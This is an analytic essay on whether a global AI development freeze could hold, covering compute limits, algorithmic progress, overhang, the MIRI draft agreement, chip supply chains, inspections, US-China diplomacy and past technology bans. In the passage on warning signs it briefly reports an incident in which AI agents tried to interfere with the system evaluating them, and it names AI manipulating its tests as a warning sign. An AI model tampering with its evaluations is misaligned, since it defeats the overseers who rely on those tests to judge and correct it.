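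Barnett's arithmetic is weak because it assumes chips would keep improving at the historical rate. A ban severe enough to make hardware ten times as expensive would also drive away many of the customers who fund the next generation of factories. His argument about the lowest possible cost does not depend on that rate. He infers from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does that 10²⁴ FLOP should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much computing already cost only about $1 million in 2023. If he is right, even a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would one day permit human-level systems.

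The necessary equipment also gets smaller and so easier to hide. A server with eight H100 chips, running at 40% of top speed, could perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year. A training run that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would have to need a thousand times less compute to finish on that server in a year. Even if chips don't improve, that would take 6.6 years if the compute needed halves every 8 months, and 20 years if it halves every 24. Ho and colleagues warn against pushing such extrapolations too far, because they found no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones.

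### Who benefits from efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a level of capability that others have already reached. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys more capability, so the richest developers reach levels that nobody has reached before. Leaders can therefore stay ahead even as everyone else reaches the leaders' earlier level.

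Under a compute limit, companies could not legally buy training runs larger than the cap. The access effect would bring more developers up to the limit, and better methods would raise the capabilities they could all reach within it. A rich company would lose much of its advantage over a poor one. A state outside the agreement would keep the full performance effect and could also pay for larger training runs.

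*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that small developers would nearly catch up even without a compute limit. It compares a developer that spends $1,000 on every model with one that starts at $1,000 and increases its budget 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, therefore grows about 4-fold a year for the small developer and about 14-fold for the larger one.

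The part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^−0.155, where C is effective compute. It approaches zero for both developers, so the gap between their losses first widens and then closes. With these numbers, the gap peaks about 3.3 years after the two start level, compared with about ten years under an older scaling law.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. It will complete a 69-step task about half the time. If its accuracy per step rises only slightly, to 99.5%, it can complete a task twice as long (138 steps) equally often. Small developers always approach the leaders in the long run on measures that have a maximum, such as accuracy, but the leaders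 can keep pulling away on task length.

Some dangers begin at a fixed level of ability, such as when a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Small developers eventually reach that level too, so Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls only delay such dangers. Controls can do more when attackers and defenders compete, because then it matters who is ahead. A freeze sets a fixed level by forbidding anything more capable than today's systems, so a compute limit alone could only delay its failure.

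### Whether progress would continue under a freeze

All of these trends come from years when AI companies were spending more and more on research and chips. A freeze would change that.

Testing new methods takes compute, but often not much. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett of the tenfold calculation) studied 36 innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimates that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and that eight H100 chips would also have been enough for about half. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have allowed 25,000 times as much.

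These figures exclude failed experiments and most of the later tests on larger models. The requirements are growing about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend a typical innovation would need around 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. The history of the transformer fits both Barnett's findings and those of Gundlach and colleagues. Its inventors needed few chips, but nobody could see its full value until developers trained much larger models. A compute limit would therefore hinder testing new methods more than inventing them. It would also give companies a strong reason to look for methods that perform well within the limit, and leave them plenty of spare chips for the search.

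Efficiency also depends on the amount of research done. In a common model described by Ho, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Suppose research effort has grown 2.5-fold a year, like the compute used in Barnett's experiments. All past research then equals only 1.1 years of work at today's pace. If efficiency has tripled each year over the same period, r is about 1.2.

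If a freeze held research effort at today's level, total research would double after 1.1 years, but the next doubling would take 2.2 years and the one after that 4.4. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would take about 50 years instead of four. If efficiency has been rising 10× a year, r is about 2.5, and the same gain would take almost six years instead of two. Ho considers the model badly flawed because it ignores the role of scale, so the exact figures mean little. But the results suggest that h would lengthen considerably if research merely stopped growing.

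A freeze that lets people use existing AI might not stop research from growing, because existing AI can do some of the research, as Kimi K3 did during its own development. AI models are also getting cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If even part of that trend continued, a laboratory with a fixed budget could run several times as many AI assistants each year as the year before.

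These assistants would not become more capable during the freeze, except through illegal training, so the feedback loop in which better AI builds better AI would lose a step. The assistants would also need chips for their experiments, and Ho expects a shortage of compute to hold back AI-run research even without a freeze. Still, in *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to make a halt last more than a few months. He adds that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could automate the work.

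Secrecy could slow the spread of new methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. They expect unpublished methods to spread through leaks, departing employees and independent rediscovery. A country that froze AI development alone could forbid its own researchers to publish their methods, but Chinese developers could still share theirs.

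Chip progress depends on demand, which a freeze would reduce but not eliminate. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Companies use many of those chips to run existing models, and could continue to do so under a freeze. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander assumes that a six-month pause would not slow hardware. That is reasonable for such a short pause, but over ten years chipmakers would hesitate to build factories for customers who could not train larger models.

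Alexander also roughly estimated how long a total stop could work. He used a forecasting tool that predicted transformative AI in 2040, and severely restricting everyone's computing power pushed that date back to 2070 at most. The 2040 forecast now looks late, but a thirty-year delay would be long enough to confirm many accelerationists' fears.

### Overhang

*From AGI to ASI* offers a way to estimate the overhang of unused chips and methods that a freeze would leave. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, the product of better chips (1.5×), more spending (2.5×) and better methods (3×).

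Suppose a freeze lasts five years and spending stops growing, but chips and methods improve as before. By the end, the same money buys about 1,800 times (4.5⁵) as much effective compute, which equals more than three years of normal progress. If chips improve only 1.3× a year and methods take 24 months to halve the compute needed, the factor is about 20, or a little over one year of normal progress. Once developers had put this extra effective compute to use, the five-year freeze would have delayed AI by only about two to four years.

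The jump would probably be less sudden than these factors suggest. Methods that researchers had tested only on small models might work less well on large ones. Companies would also have to reassign chips that were serving customers and connect them for training, and a large training run takes months.

Overhang raises the reward for breaking a freeze. A country that cheats in the first year can get only slightly ahead of the others. After five years, the same budget could take it much further ahead, and a small violation would be cheaper and easier to hide. An agreement that is stable when countries sign it could therefore become unstable later, even if none of them changes its mind about AI. But other members would have an overhang too and could use it as soon as they discovered the violation, so a country gains most from cheating if it can keep its project secret long enough to build a large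 lead.

Overhang also makes governments afraid to lift a freeze. Alexander argues that gradual progress is safer because developers can find faults while systems are still fairly simple, whereas a sudden jump could produce a system far more powerful than any system anyone had studied. A government could avoid the jump by raising the compute limit in steps. If it let effective compute grow tenfold each year, releasing an overhang of 1,800× would take more than three years.

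A freeze is hard to lift gradually if rivals are catching up. Alexander quotes Nora Belrose, an opponent of a pause, who warns that progress in countries outside it sets a deadline, and that as the deadline approaches, political pressure builds to end the pause quickly. Outsiders with many chips are thus likely to shorten a freeze, and perhaps to make its end more abrupt. If the members control nearly all the advanced chips, they can wait longer, so the repeated extensions that Matthew Barnett expects become more likely. Limiting chip production would reduce the overhang and weaken both effects, but it would also leave people with fewer chips to run the AI they already have.

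## What a global agreement would need in order to hold

A global freeze would last only if its members could detect cheating, keep chips away from states that refused to join, and tighten the limits as methods improved. The most detailed plan is the agreement that Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta drafted at MIRI in 2025. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but conceded that the political will did not exist.

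### The MIRI draft

The United States and China would lead as the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. Other powers could join the council later. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which few governments recognize as a state, would accept inspections under a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to bring in nearly everyone else through influence, access to chips and, if necessary, sanctions. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain six months, and that a pact between the two powers without global enforcement would probably fail within a couple of years, when the next-closest developer caught up.

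The draft limits training by compute. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Larger runs would be illegal, except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

These limits go further than freezing AI at today's level, because 10²⁴ FLOP is well below what recent models needed. Kimi K3's main training run took roughly 24 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly to leave room for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, a new model as good as Kimi K3 could be trained within the limit after about three years. If it halves every 24 months, that would take about nine years.

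Because nobody can recall released weights, the draft agreement would let people keep using existing models but cap post-training at 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek used about nine times that much to turn V3 into V3.2. For anyone who complied, the cap would therefore rule out most of the improvement that open-weight models could otherwise make in the first year of a freeze.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility, though its owner could keep it. Members would list their clusters in a register, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The drafters would look for the largest clusters first, because those can break the limit fastest:

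| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty text sets a more ambitious deadline of 120 days for members to find and register everything. The slower schedule seems more realistic for small clusters.

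The draft would also require members to ban or closely monitor research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allows training outside monitored facilities, or improves AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Researchers could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as discovering new drugs.

If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The technical body would also test newly trained models to see whether the same compute was producing more ability. Scher and colleagues think the consensus rule protects against pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes them hard to tighten. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about a revision, the old limits would stand and would permit more capable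 models as methods improved.

Non-signatories could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. If any state, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks or seizure of its chips, and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centers. Members would promise one another not to retaliate for such strikes. That promise would not bind non-signatories, and few governments would believe a threat to bomb a nuclear power.

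The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once researchers have years of success in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and the world has strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored development project. They think this could take decades. A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, so in practice it could not resume development.

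### Why chips are the point of control

Anyone can copy an algorithm, a dataset or a file of weights almost for free, but frontier training also takes thousands of specialized chips that only a few factories can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 80% to 90% of chips on processes finer than 7 nanometers, according to American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore track most new AI chips from the day they were made.

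This advantage would shrink if other states built their own supply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. A state outside the agreement and under a strict embargo would be in a similar position, although it could smuggle some chips and would still have those it already owned. Those chips would wear out within several years, so the embargo would constrain the state more over time unless better algorithms made up for the loss.

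China is much further along. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that China's drive for a domestic supply began long before the United States restricted AI chips. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026) reports that Huawei is building plants in Shenzhen to make 7-nanometer chips commercially as early as this year. China's newest immersion lithography tools, which belong to the generation before extreme ultraviolet, are not ready for production, but American and allied companies are speeding up their progress by servicing them. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) proposes using existing export rules to respond. Nobody can say when China will match the best foreign equipment, though doing so in the early 2030s would be fast.

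But China doesn't need to match it to undermine a freeze. Huawei's output for 2026 alone, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, would fill 55,000 clusters of the largest size that the MIRI draft exempts from registration. Export controls can keep most countries away from the frontier for perhaps a decade, but they can only slow China down. A global freeze therefore needs inspectors in Chinese chip factories, which requires China's consent. It would also need to stop other members from building up a chip industry and then leaving, so the draft would require both leading powers to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment and let the council cap annual chip production.

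### What inspectors could find

Large data centers are hard to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100. An aluminum smelter can use as much power as a large data center, and satellite images and electricity records give little indication of what a building is for, so someone has to inspect it from the inside.

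For now, agencies can probably detect the sites that matter most. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 H100s would take almost four months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of today's largest training runs, and 1,000 would take more than three years. To match the frontier within months, a secret project would need a site large enough to detect.

Production records can help account for chips at smaller sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes making the leading chip producers hand over production and sales records, which inspectors would compare with the chips each country declares. Inspectors could use any shortfall to estimate roughly how many chips were missing, but not where they were. The records would be incomplete from the start, because smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into China.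 The Chinese government would have to find those chips itself, and the United States would have to decide whether to believe its count.

Inspectors could learn much more inside a declared laboratory. AI Frontiers recommends "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work in each other's leading AI companies and can read, but not change, their messages, code and computing logs. They could check specific rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems run research by themselves. Each country would learn the other's trade secrets, but AI Frontiers argues that these already leak through espionage and staff who change jobs. That argument is reasonable for companies but weak for military data centers, where the MIRI draft allows lighter inspections and where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

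In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. AI Frontiers maintains that a slowdown needs no new technology. These views are closer than they seem, because human inspectors can already check a laboratory that lets them in, but no chip yet exists that can reliably report its location and use when the government holding it wants to falsify the report. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips whose reports a capable state could not easily falsify. Software updates might let existing chips report their location sooner, but owners could decline to install them. Until better chips are available, an agreement would have to keep inspectors on site or require the chips to be switched off.

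Permitted and forbidden work are also getting harder to tell apart. Training has usually needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could install slower cables to prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Reinforcement learning makes this method less reliable because it is a form of training that consists mostly of running the model.

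Existing models can now do AI research, which is a more serious problem. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought it was not obvious that ordinary use of the models of the time would bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, a treaty would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be more invasive. Leading laboratories rely on AI for a growing share of their research. A government that signed the 2025 text in 2027 would probably have to add inspections of AI use that Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

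To find secret research, the draft relies mainly on interviewing AI researchers, tracking where they work, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If the council suspected a hidden site, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country would then rely on its spies. The veto is a weakness, but it is hard to imagine either country signing a treaty without it.

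### Proposals for a deal between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026 but set no limits on training. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

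In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will reject any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. Their assumption is sound, and it is a problem for the MIRI draft because the draft would leave American companies with the better old models.

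The most obvious threat is to restrict China's access to chips, but it works only if the United States would relax its controls in return for a deal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes American policy as torn between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them firmly. The new rule on remote access to chips could serve either purpose. If Chinese leaders expect the controls to stay whatever China does, they have no reason to make concessions to have them lifted. If the United States did lift them, China could use the chips it gained to break the agreement later, so the inspectors would have to be in place first.

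In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two governments negotiate when to slow down instead of how fast to go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself or getting better at manipulating its tests. If the signs appeared before safeguards were ready, both countries would slow or stop particular kinds of development. Neither would have to trust the other, as long as cheating was detectable and had serious enough consequences.

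How detectable it must be depends on the stakes. Let d be the chance that others stop a cheat before its project succeeds, G what it gains by succeeding, and P what it loses if they catch it. Cheating does not pay when dP is greater than (1 − d)G, or

d > G/(G + P).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheats. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they need to catch more than 90%. Matthew Barnett expects defectors to gain enormously, in which case almost no inspection system would be good enough. A government that expects superintelligence to escape its control would put the gain near zero or below. Shared fear of the technology could therefore do more to make an agreement stable than adding many more inspectors would.

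Wagman's plan would also be difficult in practice because each side would need to see the warning signs inside the other's laboratories, which takes much the same access as whole-lab inspection. Some of the signs have arguably appeared already. Wagman cites the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If that attack would not have triggered the brakes, the two governments would have to agree on what more serious event would.

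According to Leicht and Singer, before any such deal, companies would first have to agree on what pacing means, for example whether it limits models' abilities or the computing power used to build new ones. Someone would then have to check compliance, and the American government would have to support the arrangement, remove legal obstacles to cooperation between companies, and propose it to other countries. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering", but Singer thinks its position could change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behavior in their own models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, however, rates China's willingness to keep robust safety commitments as low.

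The simplest proposal is a cap on electricity. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from before the September summit, suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. Data centers this large are visible from space, so each country could count the other's without entering a laboratory. Other countries, which are far behind, could build more.

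A power cap would be relatively easy to check, but it would slow AI without freezing it. One gigawatt can run about 1.4 million H100s, leaving aside cooling, and at the speeds in the table, those chips together could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a day. Companies already have enough data centers to keep training larger models for some time, and more efficient chips would do more computing per gigawatt. The cap could still be a useful first step, since it would limit the overhang and get both governments used to counting each other's sites.

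### Whether a lasting freeze needs a police state

Matthew Barnett thought a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and perhaps wars. The MIRI drafters largely agree with him about the wars. They hope diplomacy and sanctions would be enough, but their text authorizes military strikes because they do not think the agreement would deter everyone without the threat of force.

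Whether enforcing a freeze would take a police state depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. Today a government could enforce the draft's training limits by monitoring data centers, chip factories and the few organizations that own more than half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. That would burden the industry, but most people would never meet an inspector. Governments already monitor nuclear plants and banks closely without being police states.

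Enforcing the agreement would get harder as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same level of assurance, inspectors would have to register clusters a third as large each year. The threshold would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. If the compute needed halved only every 24 months, the threshold would reach one chip after eight years.

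These figures start from the draft's cautious limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the only dangerous models were those that take at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, that requirement would have to fall about 1,600-fold before one chip was enough, since a single H100 performs about 6 × 10²² FLOP in two years. The fall would take about seven years if the requirement halved every 8 months, or 21 years if it halved every 24 months. Ordinary home computers would follow later. Barnett's "few decades" is therefore a fair guess if progress is slow, but too long if it is fast.

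Scher and colleagues see the same danger. They write that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They propose restricting research to stop the decline, so that the threshold never has to fall that far. They also worry about sudden advances. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress, and another such discovery could come with little warning. An approach to AI that did not need huge amounts of computing could make the chip limits useless.

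The research ban moves the surveillance from computers to people, and it is uncertain how many people that would involve. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and think that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the number with basic technical knowledge may be in the tens of millions. Monitoring 5,000 specialists would resemble the supervision of nuclear weapons workers, while monitoring tens of millions of people would be much closer to what Barnett describes.

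Chip registration would not do much to enforce the research ban. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations that Peter Barnett studied, and the draft lets anyone own 16 without registering them. Existing AI models can also do some of the research, so the number of human experts is a less useful guide to how many people a government would need to watch. Legal penalties would still have a large effect, because most researchers want a salary, colleagues and publications, which illegal work would not offer. The ban would probably slow progress a great deal but not stop it.

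Democracies would also face a legal problem. Since 1946, the United States has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. A similar rule for AI would apply to many more people, including some who teach ordinary university courses.

Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their plan enables authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. They concede that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, and suggest defining the powers narrowly, sharing control between countries and making the system transparent. The comparison is persuasive to someone who already expects superintelligence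 soon. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what happens in the twentieth year of a freeze, because the safeguards are only brief suggestions, while the surveillance powers take up several articles of the plan.

A long freeze does not seem to need a world government from the outset, contrary to Barnett's view. Two cooperating powers that control the supply of chips could probably maintain one for five to ten years with intrusive but fairly ordinary regulation. After that, the outcome depends mostly on the research ban. If the ban works well, the freeze could last for decades while governments closely watched a limited profession. If some research continues despite the ban, governments would eventually have to choose between inspecting private computers and letting the freeze fail, and many would probably let it fail.

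### Loose and tight enforcement

Any agreement faces a trade-off that Bostrom described. Loose enforcement leaves AI development to the least cooperative states, while tight enforcement stops it everywhere. He adds that a tight system might itself lead toward global totalitarianism.

Most of the 2026 proposals are loose. A cap on data-center power or an agreement to slow down at certain warning signs would leave many companies and countries free to advance, so neither could produce permanent stagnation. Each would also give an advantage to whoever ignored it. The MIRI draft is tight, and its designers accept the risk of a very long halt because they consider superintelligence so dangerous.

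Bostrom describes how a tight freeze might continue even if nobody wanted it to be permanent. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but balks at the edge. When the date for launching superintelligence arrives, they may decide to wait a little longer, and they or their successors may decide the same the next time. Competition would normally end the delay, so he worries more about a single dominant power, or an international body with broad discretion over timing, because nobody could overtake it while it hesitated.

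The executive council in the MIRI draft would be such a body. It acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the freeze in place against the other's wishes. A member that withdrew would have to give up its chips. If the agreement instead lapsed every five years unless both powers renewed it, either could end the freeze by refusing. The freeze would be much less likely to become permanent, but each power would have a reason to prepare for its end.

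## What past technology bans show about holdouts

No country has frozen AI development, but governments and scientists have restricted many other technologies while people elsewhere continued to pursue them. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and other valuable technologies that society has slowed over safety or ethical concerns. Grace suspects that people worried about AI tend to treat a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all.

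In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has studied cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the governance researcher Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, looks more broadly at technologies, from weather weapons to a Soviet internet, that people delayed or abandoned for any reason.

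The table compares ten cases. A holdout is anyone who kept developing or using the technology, openly or in secret.

| Restraint | Who held out | What they gained | Did that end it? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Nobody openly | Nothing known | No, scientists lifted it at a conference | 7 months |
| US pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Foreign and privately funded laboratories | Freedom to continue | No, a review procedure replaced it | 3 years |
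| US export controls on encryption | Foreign software companies, free programs on the internet | Customers American companies could not serve | Largely | Until 2000, when the government lifted most of them |
| Tokugawa Japan's limits on firearms | Western powers | Much better guns and warships | Yes | About 250 years, if it was a ban at all |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | France and China | Hydrogen bombs | No | Still in force |
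| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | India, Israel, Pakistan, later North Korea | Nuclear weapons | No | Still in force |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011 | France and many others | Low-carbon electricity, some of it sold to Germany | No | Last plants closed in 2023 |
| European limits on genetically modified crops | The United States, Brazil, Argentina and others | Easier pest and weed control, exports to Europe | No | Since the late 1990s |
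| Bans on human cloning and germline editing | He Jiankui, countries with weak rules | Very little | No | Since the 1990s in many countries |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The Soviet Union, in secret | A large arsenal of doubtful use | No | Still in force |

Of the ten restraints, holdouts ended only the encryption controls and, much later, Japan's limits on guns. The recombinant DNA moratorium and the funding pause ended for other reasons, and the remaining six outlasted their holdouts.

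### Restraint that ended

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In the early 1970s biologists feared that it might turn a harmless gut bacterium into a dangerous one, and in July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop some experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The request was fairly narrow. According to *Trust in Science*, it covered two types of experiment: putting genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into self-copying DNA, and combining self-copying DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

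The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium on recombinant DNA research as "universally observed". The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to let the research resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the next year. NIH paid for most of the research, so it could punish violations by withholding money. The guidelines could be amended as researchers learned more, and within a few years researchers had found the dangers to be minimal.

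Some researchers had a lot to gain from the end of the moratorium. Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, had applied for a patent on the basic technique, which eventually earned about $255 million. One of the conference's organizers knew about the application but kept quiet, fearing that the conference would look like a way to lift the moratorium so that colleagues could profit. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports this in its summary of Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025). But the moratorium lasted only seven months, and nobody needed to break it to collect that money. The episode is good evidence that scientists can stop and restart together when they have arranged a conference to decide what comes next, but poor evidence about how long they would have tolerated a holdout.

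The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted longer. In October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 it resumed funding with a new review procedure. The pause did not bind foreign or privately funded laboratories, but foreign progress doesn't seem to have ended it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* counts it among moratoriums that governments soon lifted. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

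American export controls on encryption failed because of holdouts. The government worried about criminals and foreign spies, so it let companies export only weak encryption software, but foreign companies could sell strong versions and anyone online could download free ones. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes the failure to the growth of internet trade and the ease with which algorithms and code cross borders. The controls were losing American companies customers without keeping strong encryption from anybody. This is the nearest precedent for a ban on publishing AI methods or on sharing weights that are already public. It is a weaker precedent for a ban on training, because training requires thousands of scarce chips and encryption software does not.

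Japan's supposed retreat from firearms is the longest case and the shakiest. Many historians doubt that it was a ban. In the popular account, which Maas lists as a 250-year ban, the Tokugawa shoguns suppressed guns after Japanese armies had used them in huge numbers in the late 1500s. The shoguns licensed gunmakers and restricted who could own guns, but farmers kept plenty of them to drive wild animals off their fields. Armies lost interest partly because Japan was at peace. If the case counts at all, the holdouts did end it, since Japan rearmed within a generation after American warships arrived in 1853. It lasted more than two centuries because Japan was far from its rivals and controlled its own foreign trade, while no country today is that isolated from foreign AI.

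Sandberg has similar doubts about two other often-cited examples, China's bans on overseas trade and the Ottoman ban on printing. The Ottoman ban may be largely a story Europeans told to explain why the empire seemed backward.

### Restraint that outlasted its holdouts

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* presents the 1963 treaty as making this moratorium permanent, but leaves out that the moratorium had collapsed by then. France, which had never agreed to stop, tested its first bomb in 1960. The informal halt among rivals lasted about three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 during a crisis over Berlin and, that same year, set off the most powerful bomb ever.

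The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did better because it restricted less. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, so its members could keep improving their weapons. France and China refused to sign and used atmospheric tests to develop hydrogen bombs. The Americans and Soviets were far ahead of both and had little reason to resume atmospheric tests in response. Both holdouts eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere without joining the treaty. France moved its tests underground after 1974, under pressure from its Pacific neighbors, and China held its last atmospheric test in 1980. An AI agreement that banned only the most alarming kinds of development could survive similarly, but it would restrict much less than a freeze.

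The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a harder test, since nuclear weapons are valuable to almost any government with a dangerous neighbor. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* treats the treaty's record as the major argument against a similar one for AI. The count of five recognized nuclear powers at ratification and four more since slightly overstates the failure, because Israel probably had its first weapons before the treaty took effect in 1970. More importantly, the count leaves out the countries that stopped pursuing nuclear weapons. Maas says states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them.

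The Free Beacon argues more convincingly that American allies gave up the bomb because they expected the United States to defend them. Sandberg also thinks political pressure did more than legal restrictions. An AI coalition could try something comparable by giving members access to its best existing models, but finding an equivalent for China would be much harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons, so it is a precedent for great powers restraining smaller ones, not for giving up a technology themselves.

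Germany kept a costly ban without a treaty. A three-month moratorium in 2011 became a law that closed every reactor. This is a less striking example of a temporary measure becoming permanent than it seems, because an earlier government had already legislated a phase-out in 2002, and Chancellor Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months before the Fukushima accident. Germany's persistence despite the cost is more striking. When Russian gas supplies collapsed in 2022, the government kept the last three plants open for an extra three and a half months and then shut them.

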